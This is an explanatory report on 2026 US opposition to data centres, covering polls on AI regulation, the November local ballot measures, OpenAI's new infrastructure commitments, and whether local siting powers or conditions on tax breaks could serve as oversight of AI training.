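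The 11-point gap in support suggests that AI puts some people off, but it doesn't explain why opposition is growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that local opposition rose 12 points in four months while views of AI stayed the same. People who used AI heavily were more optimistic about it than non-users, but almost as likely to oppose a data centre nearby (60 percent compared with 64 percent).

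*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults conducted in July and August. The share who said data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby had risen from 30 percent in January to 49 percent. Over the same period, the share who said they were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 percent, and for home energy costs from 38 to 50 percent.

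Americans' objections to data centres go beyond not wanting one nearby. In late August, 51 percent of Americans said new data centres were bad for the country and 20 percent said they were good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

### Polls on regulating or pausing AI

Most Americans also want stricter rules for AI. In Annenberg's survey, 68 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate it, and 8 percent said "too much". *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in autumn 2025. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation, with oversight like that of medicines, rather than self-regulation by the industry.

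*Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) asked voters that December to choose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and advancing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI.

Fewer polls have covered a pause. In September 2026 Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent were in favour. Because the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, the result doesn't measure support for each separately.

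### State bills and the November votes

By June 2026, 14 states had considered pausing data centre construction, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium, which would have covered sites above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. By summer, New York and Texas were pausing permits for large data centres, Annenberg noted. Dozens of local governments had adopted their own moratoria by May, HotHardware reported.

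*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on 3 November. They chose the option less favourable to data centres in 40 of them.

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Ban large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Approved |
| Pause construction for six months | 3 | Approved |
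| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| State opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| State support, without legal force | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezone land, allow a site or uphold negotiating terms | 6 | Defeated |
| Add a review of industrial projects, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Across the country, 77 percent of the votes went against data centres, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). In such a figure, a refusal to rezone one field counts the same as a permanent ban on data centres. Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), likewise sorts every measure into "restrict" or "allow".

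The towns aren't a random sample either. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which need organised opponents to collect signatures. The results are strong evidence of what those towns want, but they don't show how a town without a campaign would vote. Unlike poll answers, most of the results have legal force.

Data centres also featured in elections for higher office. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers". The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for a pause on construction. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, but Ruddock (2026) cautions in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that a single issue rarely decides a statewide or national race, and voters were also thinking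 about the cost of living and immigration enforcement. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* credits the issue with a "huge impact", but a poll on local construction can't establish that.

Democrats took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996, after campaigns in which electricity bills were a central issue. This result was less prominent but may matter more in practice, because the commission regulates the state's main electricity company and can influence how much data centres pay for the grid.

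### OpenAI's commitments

Two days after the election, OpenAI published *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, lists its promises:

- Pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, and protect other customers if a project is cancelled or delayed.
- Use less power when demand on the grid is high.
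- Stop asking local officials to sign general non-disclosure agreements.
- Publish construction plans and noise forecasts before building, then report every year.
- Write the terms for each site into a public "local compact".

OpenAI told reporters that it had been preparing these commitments before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*). That is believable, since it had already promised in January to pay for its electricity. The year of local opposition is a more likely cause of the commitments than the vote itself.

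EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) notes that the promises cover only future US campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. Other companies build many of the sites it uses. In southern Ohio, for example, SB Energy is developing a data centre for OpenAI, which has made separate promises there, including yearly reports on water and energy use. A utility commission could turn such promises into binding terms for every developer. OpenAI has asked lawmakers to limit non-disclosure agreements and to make developers cover their electricity costs.

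### Can siting powers oversee AI?

Supporters of using these powers can argue that they give communities leverage. A developer needs permission before it builds, when delay is expensive and it has no open site it could threaten to close. Communities have already used this leverage to obtain money, information and smaller projects. The investor Kevin O'Leary said a planned data centre in Utah would shrink after lawmakers demanded cuts, according to a Fox Business headline.

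A limit on electricity is also a rough limit on compute. Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about the power that 20,000 H100 chips and their servers need. At 40 percent of top speed, those chips could perform 10^25 operations in about two weeks, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than that pose systemic risk. A site just below the Ohio limit could therefore train such a model, while the towns would ban a larger site that only streams films.

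Local limits may also just move construction elsewhere. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) notes that city restrictions carry less weight than state ones. The Ohio project sits partly on federal land, where local zoning usually has little force. In *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) look to partnerships abroad, and Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports strong support for new data centres in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Indonesia. Training is especially easy to move because it doesn't need to be close to users. A town that refuses a site may therefore have less influence over training, which worries AI regulators most, than over other data-centre work.

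None of the November measures regulates what anyone does with the chips, whereas the export rules at least take into account who will use them. A planning board has no staff to judge a training run, and a court might well strike down a zoning condition about one. Attaching conditions to tax breaks is more promising, since no company is entitled to a tax break. Ruddock cites a projection that the Texas sales tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion. A legislature could grant such an exemption only to operators that verify their largest customers and report very large training runs to an AI authority. Companies could still decline the exemption if they cared more about secrecy than the money.
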